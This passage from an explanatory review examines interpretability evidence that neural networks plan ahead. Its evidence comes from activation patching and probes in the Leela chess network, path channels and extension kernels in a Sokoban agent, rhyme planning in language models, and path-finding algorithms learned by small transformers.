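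The preprint calls the findings an "existence proof" of learned look-ahead, while Jenner and colleagues' NeurIPS abstract calls them "clear evidence". "Existence proof" is more exact, because showing that a network sometimes looks ahead requires only that the effects be large in some positions, and in those positions they are very large.

### Fifth and seventh moves

Cruz extended the experiments to the player's third and fourth turns, which are the fifth and seventh moves. He first sorted the puzzles by their target squares, because Leela seemed to handle captures differently from other replies. The target squares are numbered in the order they are first used, and each move gets the digit of the square it lands on. The example with the knight and rook is a 112 puzzle, since the first two moves land on g6 and the third lands elsewhere. In a 123 puzzle, all three targets differ.

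With five moves, the effect of patching the fifth target depended heavily on the pattern of the last three:

| Last three moves | What happens on the board | Example | Effect of patching the fifth target |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAC | The opponent takes the piece that just moved, and the player then moves elsewhere | 11223 | Strong |
| ABC | All three moves land on different squares | 11234 | Moderate |
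| ACC | The player takes the piece that the opponent just moved | 11233 | Barely visible |

The same order holds for the third move in three-move puzzles, where patching the third target does most in 112 and least in 122.

Cruz had to relax the filter to get even 2,200 puzzles for the seventh move. The relaxed filter let the small network assign the first move a probability of up to 20 per cent and ignored its assessment of the opponent's reply. Patching the seventh target had a small effect that varied from one pattern to another. On puzzles of the form 1123456, a probe for the seventh target did only slightly better than one trained on a random network. Because the evidence for the seventh move is thin, Cruz puts the limit of Leela's look-ahead at about this point.

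Attention head L12H12 appears to respond to a capture followed by a move elsewhere, whether that happens on moves 1 to 3 or moves 3 to 5. It isn't tied to the third move. In 11223 puzzles, it carries information from the fifth target to both the first and the third. In 11233 puzzles, where the last three moves have the unfavourable ACC pattern, it mostly carries information from the third target to the first, as in the shorter puzzles. It also shows small signs of responding the same way on moves 5 to 7.

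L12H12 also matters more when the line ends in checkmate. Another head, L12H17, matters more in lines that don't, and it seems to matter mainly in puzzles longer than three moves. The account has exceptions. A 12334 puzzle ends in the favourable AAC pattern, so L12H12 should draw mainly on the fifth target, but it draws mainly on the third. In 12233 and 12234 puzzles, no single head stands out.

Cruz says he can't determine whether this is true planning or sophisticated pattern matching, and his findings support both readings. If Leela had memorised separate tricks for separate depths, one head would be unlikely to do the same job at several of them. But a general procedure for following a line of play shouldn't depend much on whether the opponent's reply is a capture, or need different heads for checkmates and other wins. The ACC result may be weak simply because taking a piece that has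 just moved needs less calculation than most third or fifth moves.

The direct route from the fifth target to the first also differs from how a textbook chess program works, which is to pass results back one move at a time, from the fifth to the third and then to the first. In 11223 puzzles, L12H12 moves information from the fifth target to both the third and the first in the same layer, so what it delivers to the third target can't be part of what it delivers to the first.

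### The opponent's replies

Looking ahead in chess requires considering the opponent's replies. Yet patching the target square of the opponent's first reply, the second move in the line, has little effect when it differs from the first move's target, and Jenner and colleagues say they are unsure why. Cruz found the same for the second and fourth moves in every group of puzzles he examined. He could still decode both moves with probes, most easily around layer 13, although the fourth was harder to decode than the player's own fifth move.

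Jenner and colleagues suggest two explanations. The reply may be so obvious in these puzzles that the network needs to store little about it, which is plausible because they selected puzzles with obvious replies. Or they may be measuring the wrong effect. The opponent's best reply is the one that hurts the player most, so if patching erased Black's capture on g6 from the network's activations, White's knight move would look no worse, and there would be no reason to expect its log odds to fall.

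If the second explanation is right, even a network that searched properly would give the observed result. A better test, which neither study ran, would use a tempting move that only one reply refutes. If the network is searching, disrupting its representation of that reply should make it more likely to choose the bad move, just as raising the 1 to a 4 makes B attractive in the two-move game.

Lin and colleagues found a more direct role for the opponent's pieces in BT4, the newer Leela network. In one position, White can checkmate immediately by taking the h7 pawn with the queen. A black rook on f7 would guard h7 if a black knight on g7 weren't in the way. BT4 has a feature that marks squares guarded by an enemy rook along a rank, and it was active on g7 but not on h7. When the researchers copied its activation to h7, the probability of the queen capture fell from 28.75 to 9.32 per cent. So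 the network's choice depends on whether the opponent could recapture. But the feature represents what a rook guards on the current board, not a predicted reply.

They also traced BT4's choice in a puzzle with the same two white moves as the running example, knight to g6 and rook to h4. Some features on g6 represented the h7 pawn's control of that square, and others on h4 represented the rook's attack. A feature in a late layer carried information about the attack back to g6. The researchers traced only one position, but they found the same route in a different network without training a probe for the third move.

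### Selected puzzles and untested comparisons

Jenner and colleagues kept only puzzles that Leela solves, because when it fails, nobody knows which future moves to look for. Their percentages therefore describe difficult tactical positions that Leela solves, and don't measure how often it looks ahead in an ordinary game.

Sandmann and colleagues relaxed one part of this selection by repeating the three kinds of experiment on 8,648 puzzles that Leela gets wrong even though its middle layers favour the right move at some point. The third target again had an unusually large effect, and a probe read the third move with up to 79 per cent accuracy, against 90 per cent on solved puzzles. In 61.6 per cent of these puzzles, zeroing the one weight in L12H12 had a larger effect than zeroing the other 4,095. The signs of look-ahead are therefore not an artefact of studying only solved puzzles. The replication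 still required Leela to find the player's later moves once the earlier ones were on the board, so it doesn't cover positions where Leela misses those moves too.

The larger gap is that Jenner and colleagues did not test whether the network compares different lines, as they acknowledge. Everything they measured concerns the correct first move and what follows it. All of their results could come from a network that followed only one promising line, or from one that followed five and chose the best. Cruz later ran an experiment on positions with two good lines.

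Jenner did describe one unpublished attempt to Filan. He and his colleagues set up a few positions in which either of two first moves led to checkmate. When they intervened on one of the moves, the network's evaluation of the position stayed high. When they intervened on both, it fell by more than the separate effects would suggest, as if the network needed only one of the wins to be available. They had no easy way to find many such positions automatically, and never turned the test into a proper experiment.

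## Several candidate moves or plans represented at once

A network that compares lines of play must represent at least two of them at once. If it does, disrupting its representation of the preferred line should make it switch to the second-best one. The lines must be mutually exclusive, so that at least one never happens, and the representation of each should include some of what would follow if it were chosen.

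Suppose a Sokoban box stands on open floor, and its target is two squares down and two squares to the right. The agent can push the box down and then right, or right and then down. A network with both candidate plans represents both routes all the way to the target, although the box can take only one.

Several other things can look like a network representing multiple plans at once. For example, the policy head might give the two opening pushes a probability of 50 per cent each, but a network that follows the rule "push boxes towards targets" would do the same without representing any route.

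Two candidate plans are harder to distinguish from uncertainty about a single plan. Suppose the activation on each square measures how likely the box is to cross it. Both routes would be half active, but the activations would only be a forecast of the agent's behaviour, and its choice might depend on something else. To rule this out, a researcher has to show that the activations along a route help determine what the agent does, and that weakening those along one route favours the other.

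Routes for different boxes can also be mistaken for alternative plans. A standard Sokoban level has four boxes, so a complete solution contains four routes, and a researcher who finds all four has found one plan. Two routes are alternatives only if they can't both happen, for instance because they start from the same box or need the same target. Much of the Sokoban evidence that seems at first to show several candidates actually shows routes for different boxes within one plan.

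### Two good lines in one chess position

Lichess puzzles are a poor place to look for rival lines, since each has a single winning move. Cruz therefore looked for puzzles in which Leela splits its probability between two first moves, 1A and 1B, giving each at least 30 per cent. In each line, Leela also had to give at least 70 per cent to one reply by the opponent, and the same to one follow-up by the player (3A or 3B). One of the two lines had to be the puzzle's recorded solution.

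The four moves had to land on four different squares, so that patching one would not directly disturb another. Cruz left out puzzles that end in checkmate, because Leela seems to process them differently, and he again kept only puzzles that the small network fails to solve. Of 4,062,423 puzzles, 609 met all the conditions.

He then patched one square at a time, using edited boards on which both 1A and 1B were still legal but much less attractive. Patching the target square of 1B consistently raised the log odds of 1A, and patching the target square of 1A did the same for 1B. This is weak evidence of look-ahead, because the policy head computes each move's logit partly from its target square. But patching the target square of 3B also often raised the log odds of 1A. There is no direct reason for the policy head to use that square for either first move, so the network's support for 1B probably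 depended partly on what would happen there two moves later.

The rise in 1A's probability doesn't require the two lines to compete inside the network. Suppose Leela gives 1A and 1B a probability of 40 per cent each and all other moves 20 per cent together. If patching lowers the logit of 1B by 1 and changes nothing else, 1B falls to about 20 per cent and 1A rises to about 54 per cent, because the probabilities must add up to one. The log odds of 1A rise by about 0.55 even though its logit stays the same. So the experiment is evidence that Leela represents a future for each of the two moves, but it doesn't show that Leela compares those futures before the output.

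As in the puzzles with one line, patching alone can't show that the activations on 3B's square represent the follow-up itself. Cruz's evidence for the two lines comes from patching and ablation, and doesn't include a probe that identifies both follow-ups from the same activations.

The effects were smaller than in puzzles with one line. Cruz attributes this largely to the divided probability, and notes that in half to two thirds of the puzzles the two first moves were not very evenly matched. He reports results for four groups of 36, 111, 49 and 71 puzzles, sorted by the pattern of target squares. Patching the rival line's squares seemed to matter most in the groups where the opponent captures the piece that has just moved, which are also the groups where attention head L12H12 is most active.

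L12H12 handled the two lines separately. When Cruz zeroed its attention weights one by one, the important ones carried information from 3A to 1A and from 3B to 1B, with no significant transfer between the lines. A single head can do this in one pass because it applies all its attention weights at once. A search would need to keep the lines apart, since a good follow-up to 1B is no reason to play 1A.

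The separation did not hold in positions where both first moves lead to checkmate. Cruz found no suitable examples among the four million puzzles, so he made some by hand. In these, L12H12 also connected the follow-up in one line with the first move of the other. He suggests that Leela may be evaluating several winning lines in a sophisticated way. The head may instead simply respond to any square involved in a coming checkmate, whichever line it belongs to. Such positions may also be so rare that none appeared in Leela's training, and Leela did not always choose the checkmates.

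Leela can represent a line that it is not going to play. In one of the handmade positions, it ranked neither mating move first, but L12H12 still attended mainly, though weakly, to the squares of the two mating lines. In ordinary puzzles too, the head favoured the recorded solution even when Leela ranked another move first, which agrees with what Sandmann and colleagues found in thousands of failed puzzles. Most of the earlier evidence of look-ahead concerned only the move that Leela chose.

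But the 609 puzzles include only positions where Leela gives both first moves a high probability. The results do not show whether it represents an alternative when one move gets nearly all the probability. A conventional search program would consider alternatives in those positions too, even if it then rejected them.

### What the Sokoban probes were trained to find

In Sokoban, Bush and colleagues looked for a plan spread over the board, with a piece on each square. They defined two concepts for each square. The first is whether the agent will step onto the square again and, if so, from which direction it will next arrive. The second is whether a box will leave the square and, if so, in which direction the next push will send it. Each concept has five possible values: up, down, left, right and never.

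The correct values depend on what the agent does later, so they can't be read from the board alone. The researchers let the agent play each level to the end, then worked backwards to label every square at every step. They trained the probes on about 107,000 steps from 3,000 levels and tested them on about 26,000 steps from 1,000 others.

The smallest probes had 160 parameters and received only the 32 numbers that one layer stores for one square. Larger probes received a patch of nine squares. The table gives the F1 scores for the network's second layer, averaged over the five values, next to the scores of matching probes trained on the raw board.

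| Concept | Network, one square | Raw board, one square | Network, nine squares | Raw board, nine squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direction in which a box leaves | 0.93 | 0.25 | 0.95 | 0.52 |
| Direction from which the agent enters | 0.86 | 0.23 | 0.89 | 0.46 |

Including neighbouring squares in the input greatly improves the raw-board probes but barely improves the network probes. The network therefore seems to store the plan for each square at that square, and an observer can draw the whole plan as a map of arrows. The arrows usually connect into paths from boxes to targets. Bush and colleagues found more mistakes in the agent's own path than in the boxes' paths, mostly where the agent walks without pushing a box. They suspect the agent plans the boxes' routes and then fills in its own movements.

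To test whether the agent uses these plans, they built 200 levels by rotating and reflecting 25 designs. In each level, three boxes stand next to targets and the fourth can take a short or a long route. They then steered the activations with the probe's vectors, adding the "never" vector along the short route and, on the box's starting square, the vector for the direction that leads to the long route.

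The agent solved the level by the long route 56 per cent of the time when the researchers intervened in the first layer, 73 per cent in the second and 81 per cent in the third. When they used random vectors of similar length instead, the rates were 32, 31 and 4 per cent. They specified only the first push of the long route, so the agent had to work out the rest.

This is good evidence that the plan influences the agent's actions, but it doesn't show that the long route was already a candidate. The agent may have represented only the short route at first and built the long one after the researchers erased the short one. That explanation would still be possible even if erasing the short route were enough by itself. To show that the long route was already a candidate, researchers would need to find both routes in the activations before intervening.

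The probes are badly suited to finding both. A probe can give only one answer for each square and is trained to match what the agent eventually did, so a route that the agent considers and rejects can appear only as an error. In the example with the box on open floor, the box's own square would need both "down" and "right", but the probe can report only one. This may partly explain why Taufeeque's 2024 study, which also relied on probes, found a plan but no alternatives.

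### Plans that grow side by side

Bush and colleagues nevertheless describe the agent's method as parallel, because it extends several parts of its plan during one tick. In one example, two routes grow backwards from the two topmost targets at the same time. A standard planning program extends one position at a time, but the network's convolutions update every square at once, which makes them well suited to parallel planning.

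In the examples given, the routes built in parallel belong to different boxes or different targets, and the agent plans to complete all of them as parts of one solution. This parallel construction is an interesting feature of the algorithm, but it is not evidence that the agent compares alternative solutions.

Another set of examples comes closer. In five levels built for the purpose, the decoded plan at first sent two boxes to the same target, which can hold only one. In one level, the plan sent both the upper-left and lower-left boxes to the leftmost target for the first three ticks. The upper-left box could reach no other target, and over the next two ticks the plan changed to send the lower-left box elsewhere.

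The network represented the two conflicting routes at once, but each box had only one route at any moment. An agent that plans for each box separately, then notices a clash and repairs it, would produce the same sequence without ever holding two complete solutions. The researchers also chose these few cases as illustrations, so we can't tell from them how common such conflicts are.

### Path channels

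Taufeeque and colleagues read the plan more directly, by inspecting all 96 channels of their network's hidden state. Many of the channels stand for a single direction of movement. If the channel for pushing a box down is strongly active on a square, a box that reaches that square will probably go down from there. The 59 "path channels" consist of 20 such channels for boxes, 10 for the agent and 29 that combine several directions. Most of the other channels show the locations of objects, encode the next action or have no clear interpretation.

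Reading the channels directly avoids the main limitation of the probes. "Down" and "right" have separate channels, so both can be active on the same square at once, and the reader doesn't have to choose between them.

Suppose one box must cross a square moving right, and another box will later cross the same square moving down. A map with one arrow per square can't record both pushes, and the box concept that Bush and colleagues defined records only the next one. DRC(3,3) uses separate short-term and long-term channels for each direction, so it can represent both pushes. The short-term channels predict movements up to about ten steps ahead, and the long-term channels also predict later ones.

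While the first box is still waiting to move right, the short-term channel for "right" is active on the square and suppresses the short-term channel for "down". The later push is meanwhile active in the long-term channel for "down". Once the first box has gone, the suppression ends and the later push moves into the short-term channel. In three of the four directions, the long-term activation then declines. (For "up" it does not.)

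Here, two opposing arrows on one square represent two pushes that the agent will carry out one after the other, not two candidates. The long-term channels let it store a later part of the plan without interfering with an earlier part. Identifying competing candidates in this network therefore requires checking which box each activation belongs to and when the push is due.

The ablation experiment described earlier confirms that the path channels carry the plan from one step to the next. The researchers erased what each channel had stored and recomputed its activation from the previous observation only, which removed its long-term information but kept its short-term computations. The solve rate fell by 57.6 per cent when they did this to the path channels and by 10.5 per cent when they did it to the others. The agent therefore needs its stored plan, but the experiment can't show whether the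 agent also stored rejected routes, because erasing the memory removes chosen and rejected routes together.

The interventions are more useful for that purpose. Taufeeque and colleagues took 10,000 moves from ordinary levels and edited the agent's activations to change the action it was about to take.

| What they edited | Share of moves changed as intended (%) |
|---|---|
| Path channels for boxes | 86.3 |
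| Probe for boxes | 82.5 |
| Path channels for the agent | 53.2 |
| Probe for the agent | 20.7 |
| Path channels for boxes and the agent together | 88.1 |
| Channels for the next action, on the agent's square | 98.9 |
| Channels for the next action, spread over the whole board | 99.7 |

The channels do only slightly better than the probe for boxes, and the difference may not be meaningful because each figure has a margin of error of about two points. The difference is large for the agent's own movements, though the channels still score only 53.2 per cent there because the sample included moves in which the agent was pushing a box. The near-perfect scores in the last two rows are for the channels just before the output, so they are weak evidence of planning.

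Path channels drive the agent's behaviour, so if the network represents two rival routes in them, either could steer the agent. This makes the routes hard to explain as a forecast that the agent's decision doesn't use.

### Two routes for the same box

Taufeeque and colleagues built a level with one box that could reach its target by two equally good routes, either down then right or right then down. At the second tick of the first step, both routes were visible in the box channels. On the box's own square, the channels for "down" and "right" had similar activations.

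This is the clearest case of rival candidates in Sokoban. The box can leave its square in only one direction, so the agent can't carry out both routes. Each route also includes a later push around its own corner, so the routes are more than alternative next moves. Over the following steps, the routes grew from both ends, and then one suppressed the other through connections between the channels. When the researchers cut those connections, both routes stayed active. The first signs of a route come from filters that respond to a box or a target, and at that stage they may be little more than suggestions about which way to push. The case for two plans therefore depends on the longer routes that the network builds from them.

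Levels with two equally good routes are unusual, and the researchers made this one to see the competition clearly. It doesn't show how often the network represents two routes for a box in ordinary levels, or whether the network ever represents a route much worse than the leading one. Search would be more useful in the latter case, since a route that looks bad at first may turn out to be the only one that works.

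Rejected routes may be represented more widely, though the evidence is slight. Taufeeque and colleagues tried to predict each channel's activation from the objects on the board and the moves that the agent and boxes later made. For the box channels, the predictions had an average correlation of 66 per cent with the real activations. They list rejected alternatives among the things this method can't capture. Some of the unexplained activity could therefore represent routes that the agent considered and dropped, but it could also reflect the gradual build-up of the chosen plan or the split between short-term and long-term channels.

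They also report that the path channels and the competition between them appear in four other networks, trained the same way from different random starting points. So the arrangement is probably not an accident of one training run, though all five networks share the same architecture and game.

### Rhyming words in language models

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey et al., 2025) examines how Anthropic's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a rhyming couplet. After a first line that ended in "grab it", features for two candidate rhymes, "rabbit" and "habit", were active before the model had written any of the second line. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a line that ended in "habit".

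The line can end in "rabbit" or "habit" but not both, and the model used "habit" when "rabbit" was removed. This is close to how rival candidates should behave, although the result comes from one couplet. It also doesn't show that the model worked out where each word would lead and compared the results, since a strong association between sounds could supply both words.

Later tests suggest that planning rhymes this way is far from universal. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) examined 14 open models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families, the largest with 70 billion parameters. They focused on the newline token between the first and second lines. In all three families, probes at this token were better at predicting the last word of the second line in larger models.

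Patching gave a different result. Ma and Rui took pairs of first lines that differed in their last word, such as "fright" and "fear", and copied activations from one run into the other. If the newline carries the plan for the rhyme, copying its activations should make the second line rhyme with the other word. When they copied the newline's activations at every layer, the rhyme changed in 67 per cent of samples from the 27-billion-parameter Gemma-3 model. In the other 13 models, it changed in at most 7 per cent.

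The other models depend on the last word of the first line throughout. Copying that word's activations usually changes the rhyme in all but the smallest models. This is weak evidence of planning, because a model could write most of the second line without representing an ending, then attend to "fright" and choose a rhyme only when it reaches the end. According to Ma and Rui, Maar and colleagues (2026) reached a similar result with steering, and found that most open models of up to 30 billion parameters rely on the last word.

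In the large Gemma model, the information does move to the newline, around layer 30 of 62. Ma and Rui traced the transfer to five attention heads. Copying only what those heads carried from the last word to the newline changed the rhyme in 57 per cent of samples, nearly as many as the 63 per cent changed by replacing everything at the newline in the best single layer. These figures are rough because they come from five pairs of lines with 20 samples each, but the contrast with the other models is clear.

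Even in Gemma, the test concerns one rhyme at a time. Ma and Rui counted a success whenever the new line rhymed with the other word, regardless of which rhyming word the model used. After a line ending in "fear", the newline might represent "near", "appear" and "year" as separate options, or only their shared sound.

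## Plans built forward from the start and backward from the goal

A planner can build a route by forward expansion, which starts from the present state and adds what could happen next, or by backward chaining, which starts from the goal and adds what would have to happen just before it. Bidirectional search does both at once and joins the two parts where they meet.

The direction of search can greatly change the amount of computation needed. With three options at every step and a goal eight steps away, forward expansion reaches 3⁸ = 6,561 end states. Two four-step searches, one from each end, reach 2 × 3⁴ = 162, but they also have to find a state they share. Comparing all 81 states on one side with all 81 on the other would take 6,561 comparisons and cancel the saving, so search programs store one side's states in an indexed table and look up the other side's states in it.

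These figures assume that every state has three predecessors as well as three successors. If each state has only one predecessor, backward chaining gets from the goal to the start in eight steps, with no alternatives to consider.

On an open grid the saving is smaller, because many routes lead to the same square. A search of up to eight steps from one square covers 145 squares, while two searches of up to four steps cover at most 82. For a network that updates every square at once, the number of squares searched matters less than the number of operations it must carry out in sequence. Building a path from both ends roughly halves that number.

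### How the Sokoban network extends a path

DRC(3,3) builds its plans both forward from the start and backward from the goal. Bush and colleagues saw this in the plans their probes decoded. *Interpreting learned search* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), a version of the *Path Channels* paper, traced it to the weights that feed the path channels.

The plan begins in the encoder, the part of the network that turns the picture of the board into activations. The encoder has no nonlinear steps, so the researchers could combine its weights with those of the next layer into a single 9×9 filter for each channel and see what the channel responds to. The filters for box movement activate squares ahead of a box in the channel's direction and squares leading up to a target. In the "right" channel, these are squares to the right of a box and to the left of a target. The network therefore has short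 path segments at both the box and the target before it starts to connect them.

Kernels in the recurrent layers then lengthen the segments. A 3×3 kernel computes a square's new value as a weighted sum of the old values of that square and its eight neighbours. If the left neighbour has a weight of 1 and the rest have 0, the kernel copies the pattern one square to the right. Pushing a box to the right also moves it one square, so a kernel can encode the change of position that a move causes.

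For a corridor running from left to right, with x as the number of the square, an idealised pair of kernels for the "right" channel would be:

- forward: new(x) = old(x) + old(x − 1)
- backward: new(x) = old(x) + old(x + 1)

The forward kernel extends the path because a box pushed right from square 3 arrives on square 4, and will leave square 4 to the right if it keeps going. The backward kernel works because a box that must be pushed right from square 8 can reach that square by being pushed right from square 7. Suppose the box is on square 1, the target is on square 9, and the encoder has activated only squares 1 and 8. After three applications of both kernels, the forward kernel has activated squares 2 to 4 and the backward kernel has activated squares 5 to 7, which completes the path. The forward kernel alone would have needed seven applications to get from square 1 to square 8.

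Turn kernels connect one direction's channel to another's. For example, the "right" channel on a given square can draw on the "up" channel in two places. If "up" is active on the square below, a box will arrive from there and could then go right. If "up" is active on the next square to the right, a box has to reach that square before it can go up, and a push to the right would take it there. One kernel can contain both weights, and Taufeeque and colleagues found that the same turn kernel does handle both forward and backward turns. (The real weights are less tidy than these, partly because many channels are shifted by a square or two relative to the board.)

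The straight kernels have larger weights than the turn kernels, so a path normally continues straight and turns only when it can't go on. *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, a set of conference slides by the same researchers, describes paths as extending in straight lines first, then turning near walls or squares where a path runs at right angles.

Negative signals stop the kernels from extending every path through the walls. Similar signals stop a finished path at its ends. For example, in the "right" channel of the second layer, the extension kernels spill over onto the squares of the box and the target at the two ends of the path, and contributions from the encoder and from channels that mark targets cancel this spillover. Negative values can also travel back along a path and prune it.

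Other kernels use the same one-square shifts to convert the plan for the boxes into a plan for the agent. To push a box down, the agent has to stand on the square above it, and one of the "agent down" channels copies a "box down" channel shifted up by one square. After each move, filters detect the new positions of the agent and the boxes, and erase from the plan the squares that are no longer needed.

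A path can grow by more than one square per tick, because each direction has several channels in different layers, and each layer can add a square. On a 20×20 board, the plan extended 7 to 10 squares from the box and from the target within the first four steps.

### Whether the kernels are a transition model

Taufeeque and colleagues call the extension kernels a transition model, the part of a planner that works out which state an action leads to. The name is partly justified, because the weights encode that a push to the right moves a box one square that way. The same weights apply on every square of every board, so the network hasn't memorised routes for particular levels.

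A complete transition model for Sokoban would take the whole board and an action, and return the board after the action. The network has no unified board state and extends each box's path separately. Extending a box's path by one square doesn't show whether the agent can get behind the box to push it, so that information has to come from somewhere else in the network. The slides describe the kernels as encoding how to update the plan, which is a narrower claim and closer to what the weights do.

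Still, this is unusually direct evidence about how a network builds a plan. A probe can show that a path got longer between two ticks, but not which computation lengthened it.

### Scaling the weights for larger boards

If kernels extend the path one square at a time, long paths may fail because the signal fades on the way. Taufeeque and colleagues found this failure on boards much larger than the 10×10 ones used in training, where activations decay with distance and the original network can't extend a plan beyond about 10 to 15 squares.

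They tried to fix this by multiplying the weights that update and maintain the hidden state by a constant. The network's own output layers accept only 10×10 boards, so the researchers replaced them with a 135-parameter probe that predicts the next action from the last layer with 77.9 per cent accuracy. The network solved a zigzag level up to 15×15 with its original weights and up to 25×25 with those weights multiplied by 1.2. On another level, where it first has to follow a dead end and abandon it, the network solved the 20×20 version but not the 30×30 or 40×40 versions with its original weights, and solved the 40×40 version with the scaled weights.

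The main text of *Path Channels* gives the factor for the 40×40 level as 1.4. The detailed account in the appendix of *Interpreting learned search* gives 1.2, and shows that with 1.4 the plan there gets stuck in a loop while the activations elsewhere change chaotically, so 1.2 is probably correct.

A rough calculation shows why the useful range is so narrow. Suppose each extension keeps 85 per cent of the previous square's activation. After 15 squares, about 9 per cent (0.85¹⁵) remains. Multiplying the weights by 1.2 raises the rate to 1.02, so the signal arrives at about its original strength. Multiplying them by 1.4 raises the rate to 1.19, so every signal grows until it reaches the maximum the network allows, and a mistaken path ends up as strong as a good one. The true dynamics are more complicated, but they seem to fail in the same two ways, with signals either fading out or all reaching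 the maximum.

The result supports the researchers' account, since they worked out from the weights why the network fails on large boards and their remedy worked. But it doesn't isolate the effect of the extension kernels, because they scaled all the recurrent weights. They report that scaling only the kernels of the path channels worked less well, so other mechanisms, perhaps including some in the unlabelled channels, also seem to need to be scaled up. The tests also used a few specially built levels rather than a large random sample.

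Taufeeque and colleagues looked for the extension kernels in the four other networks they had trained, to see whether the kernels were peculiar to one network. They labelled the channels automatically by how well each one predicted future moves. On the original network, this method matched the manual labels for box and agent channels only moderately well, with an F1 score of 73.7 per cent. When the researchers averaged the kernels between the channels labelled this way, all four networks had the same pattern of forward and backward extension. They did not repeat the weight-scaling test on these networks.

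### Climbing a tree from the goal

Some transformers that find paths in graphs work from one end only. Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer*, trained a six-layer transformer with one attention head per layer and 1.2 million parameters to find paths in trees. Each tree has 16 numbered nodes joined by arrows, or edges. Every node except the root has one parent, and no node has more than two children. The prompt lists the edges, then the goal, then the root, and the network has to write out the path from root to goal.

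After training on 150,000 trees, the network wrote the whole path correctly for 99.7 per cent of 15,000 new trees. It can't have memorised every possible tree, because there are about 2 × 10²⁰ labelled trees of this size, by the researchers' formula.

The network writes the path from the root downward, but it computes each step by tracing the tree upward from the goal. In a small tree with the edges R→A, R→B, A→C, A→D, B→E, E→F and F→G, where R is the root and G is the goal, the first step should be B.

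| Layer | What the attention head does | Chain at the last token |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Joins the two ends of each edge and copies the goal to the last token | G |
| 2 | Finds the edge F→G and copies F | F, G |
| 3 | Finds the edge E→F and copies E | E, F, G |
| 4 | Finds the edge B→E and copies B | B, E, F, G |
| 5 | Finds the edge R→B and copies R | R, B, E, F, G |

The chain has now reached the root, so the head in the sixth layer cannot extend it further. The node below the root is B, so the network writes B and repeats the computation with B as the current node.

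The prompt gives the two ends of an edge as separate tokens, so layer 1 has to join them first. The first head copies each edge's starting node onto the token for its end node, which lets the later heads search for F and retrieve E. Brinkmann and colleagues call these later heads "deduction heads". A linear probe identified the whole edge at the end node's token with an F1 score of 0.11 before layer 1 and 1.00 after it.

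To test this account, the researchers used causal scrubbing, which replaces an activation with one from a different input that should carry the same information if the account is right. For example, the head in layer 3 should write only the node two edges above the goal, so they replaced its output with the one it produced on a different tree that had the same node in that position. Doing this for each head preserved nearly all of the network's performance on paths of up to five edges. This test is much stricter than ablation because it would have failed if the heads were also passing on anything else the network needed.

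A single chain can cover at most five edges because the first layer joins edges and each of the other five adds one node. For longer paths, the network also builds chains at tokens that carry no useful information, such as commas, which Brinkmann and colleagues call register tokens. Each of these chains starts at another node in the tree and climbs from there. If the last token holds the chain B→C→G and a register token holds A→E→B, the network can join them at B. Patching the register tokens after layer 4 had no effect on predictions for paths of up to four edges and very little effect at five, but substantially changed predictions for longer paths.

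When this is not enough, the network uses a heuristic that doesn't depend on the goal and favours children of the current node that have children of their own. The last two heads implement it by ignoring the edges that leave the current node and using every other edge to raise the score of the node where it starts and lower the score of the node where it ends. If all the edges counted equally, the example tree would give A a score of 2 and B a score of 1 at the root, so the heuristic alone would choose A, the wrong branch.

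A single small network contains a backward-chaining algorithm, a way of joining partial results, and a rule of thumb. Which one determines the answer depends largely on the length of the path. A researcher who tested only long paths might have missed the backward-chaining algorithm.

The backward chaining doesn't meet the working definition of search, though, because each node has only one parent and the network never has two candidates to compare. In the example, the chain from the goal never touches A, C or D. Ma and Sojoudi (2026) make a similar point in *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* about earlier proofs that transformers can learn to find paths. Most of those proofs concern trees, where at most one path connects any two nodes and there is little need for genuine search.

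### Merging sets of reachable nodes

*Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (Saparov et al., 2024) uses graphs in which a node may have several parents as well as several children, and the edges never form a loop. Given a start and a goal, the network must output the next node on a path between them. Climbing from parent to parent is no longer enough, because working backward from the goal now also involves choices.

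The training data mattered a great deal. The researchers measured difficulty by lookahead, roughly the number of steps the network must examine to tell the right branch from the wrong ones. Randomly generated graphs usually have a lookahead of one or two, and a network trained on them did poorly even at a lookahead of five. The researchers therefore designed a balanced set of graphs, with every lookahead equally common and no useful shortcuts. A six-layer network trained on 883 million of these examples came close to perfect accuracy on graphs it had not seen.

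Saparov and colleagues propose that each node's token stores a set of nodes that can be reached from it. At every layer, attention copies in the set of a node at the edge of the current set, and the token keeps everything in both. In a chain of nodes numbered 1 to 9, the set at node 1 could grow like this:

| After layer | Furthest node known to be reachable from 1 | Sets merged |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | The edge itself |
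| 2 | 3 | 1 reaches 2, and 2 reaches 3 |
| 3 | 5 | 1 reaches 3, and 3 reaches 5 |
| 4 | 9 | 1 reaches 5, and 5 reaches 9 |

The range can double at each layer because the model builds a set of reachable nodes for every node in parallel. When it extends node 1's set to include what node 5 can reach, it has already computed node 5's set. Four layers cover eight edges here, whereas a single deduction chain would need nine layers, including the one that joins the edges.

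This search starts at every node at once, regardless of where the start or goal is, so it is neither forward expansion nor backward chaining in the usual sense. The sets could contain either the nodes reachable from a given node or the nodes that can reach it, and Saparov and colleagues leave open which the network stores.

To look for this algorithm, they changed the attention weights one at a time to find which ones mattered for the answer on a given graph. They then used patching to identify what information each important weight depended on. They counted a graph as explained only if an unbroken series of merges carried every node on the correct path to the last token. Across 2,000 graphs, the method explained almost all examples for the trained networks. It did not find the algorithm in an untrained network.

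The control is reassuring, because a method that looks for one pattern among many attention weights could easily find it by chance. But the criterion concerns only the merges along the correct path. To decide between two children of the start node, the network should also check whether the wrong child's set contains the goal, and that comparison would be much closer to search than the merging is. According to the paper, the networks may also use other algorithms or heuristics at the same time on some examples.

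The merges are often smaller than they could be, so the range doesn't always double. The network has more layers than it needs for the graphs that fit in its input, so there is little pressure to use each layer fully. This may explain why a network trained on lookaheads of up to 12 could also handle 13 and 14, but nothing longer. Larger graphs were harder to learn, and making the network bigger did not fix this.

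Ma and Sojoudi have since proved that a transformer can look ahead in a similar way. For any k ≥ 3, they construct weights that let a k-layer transformer look ahead 1 + 2^(k−3) steps when choosing the next node. The 2^(k−3) term doubles with each added layer, so three layers give a lookahead of two steps, six give nine, and seven give 17. This proves that such weights exist, but not that training would find them. They also prove that a simpler two-layer version, without the doubling, can learn depth-first search from suitable training data. Depth-first search follows one branch until it fails, then backs up and tries another.

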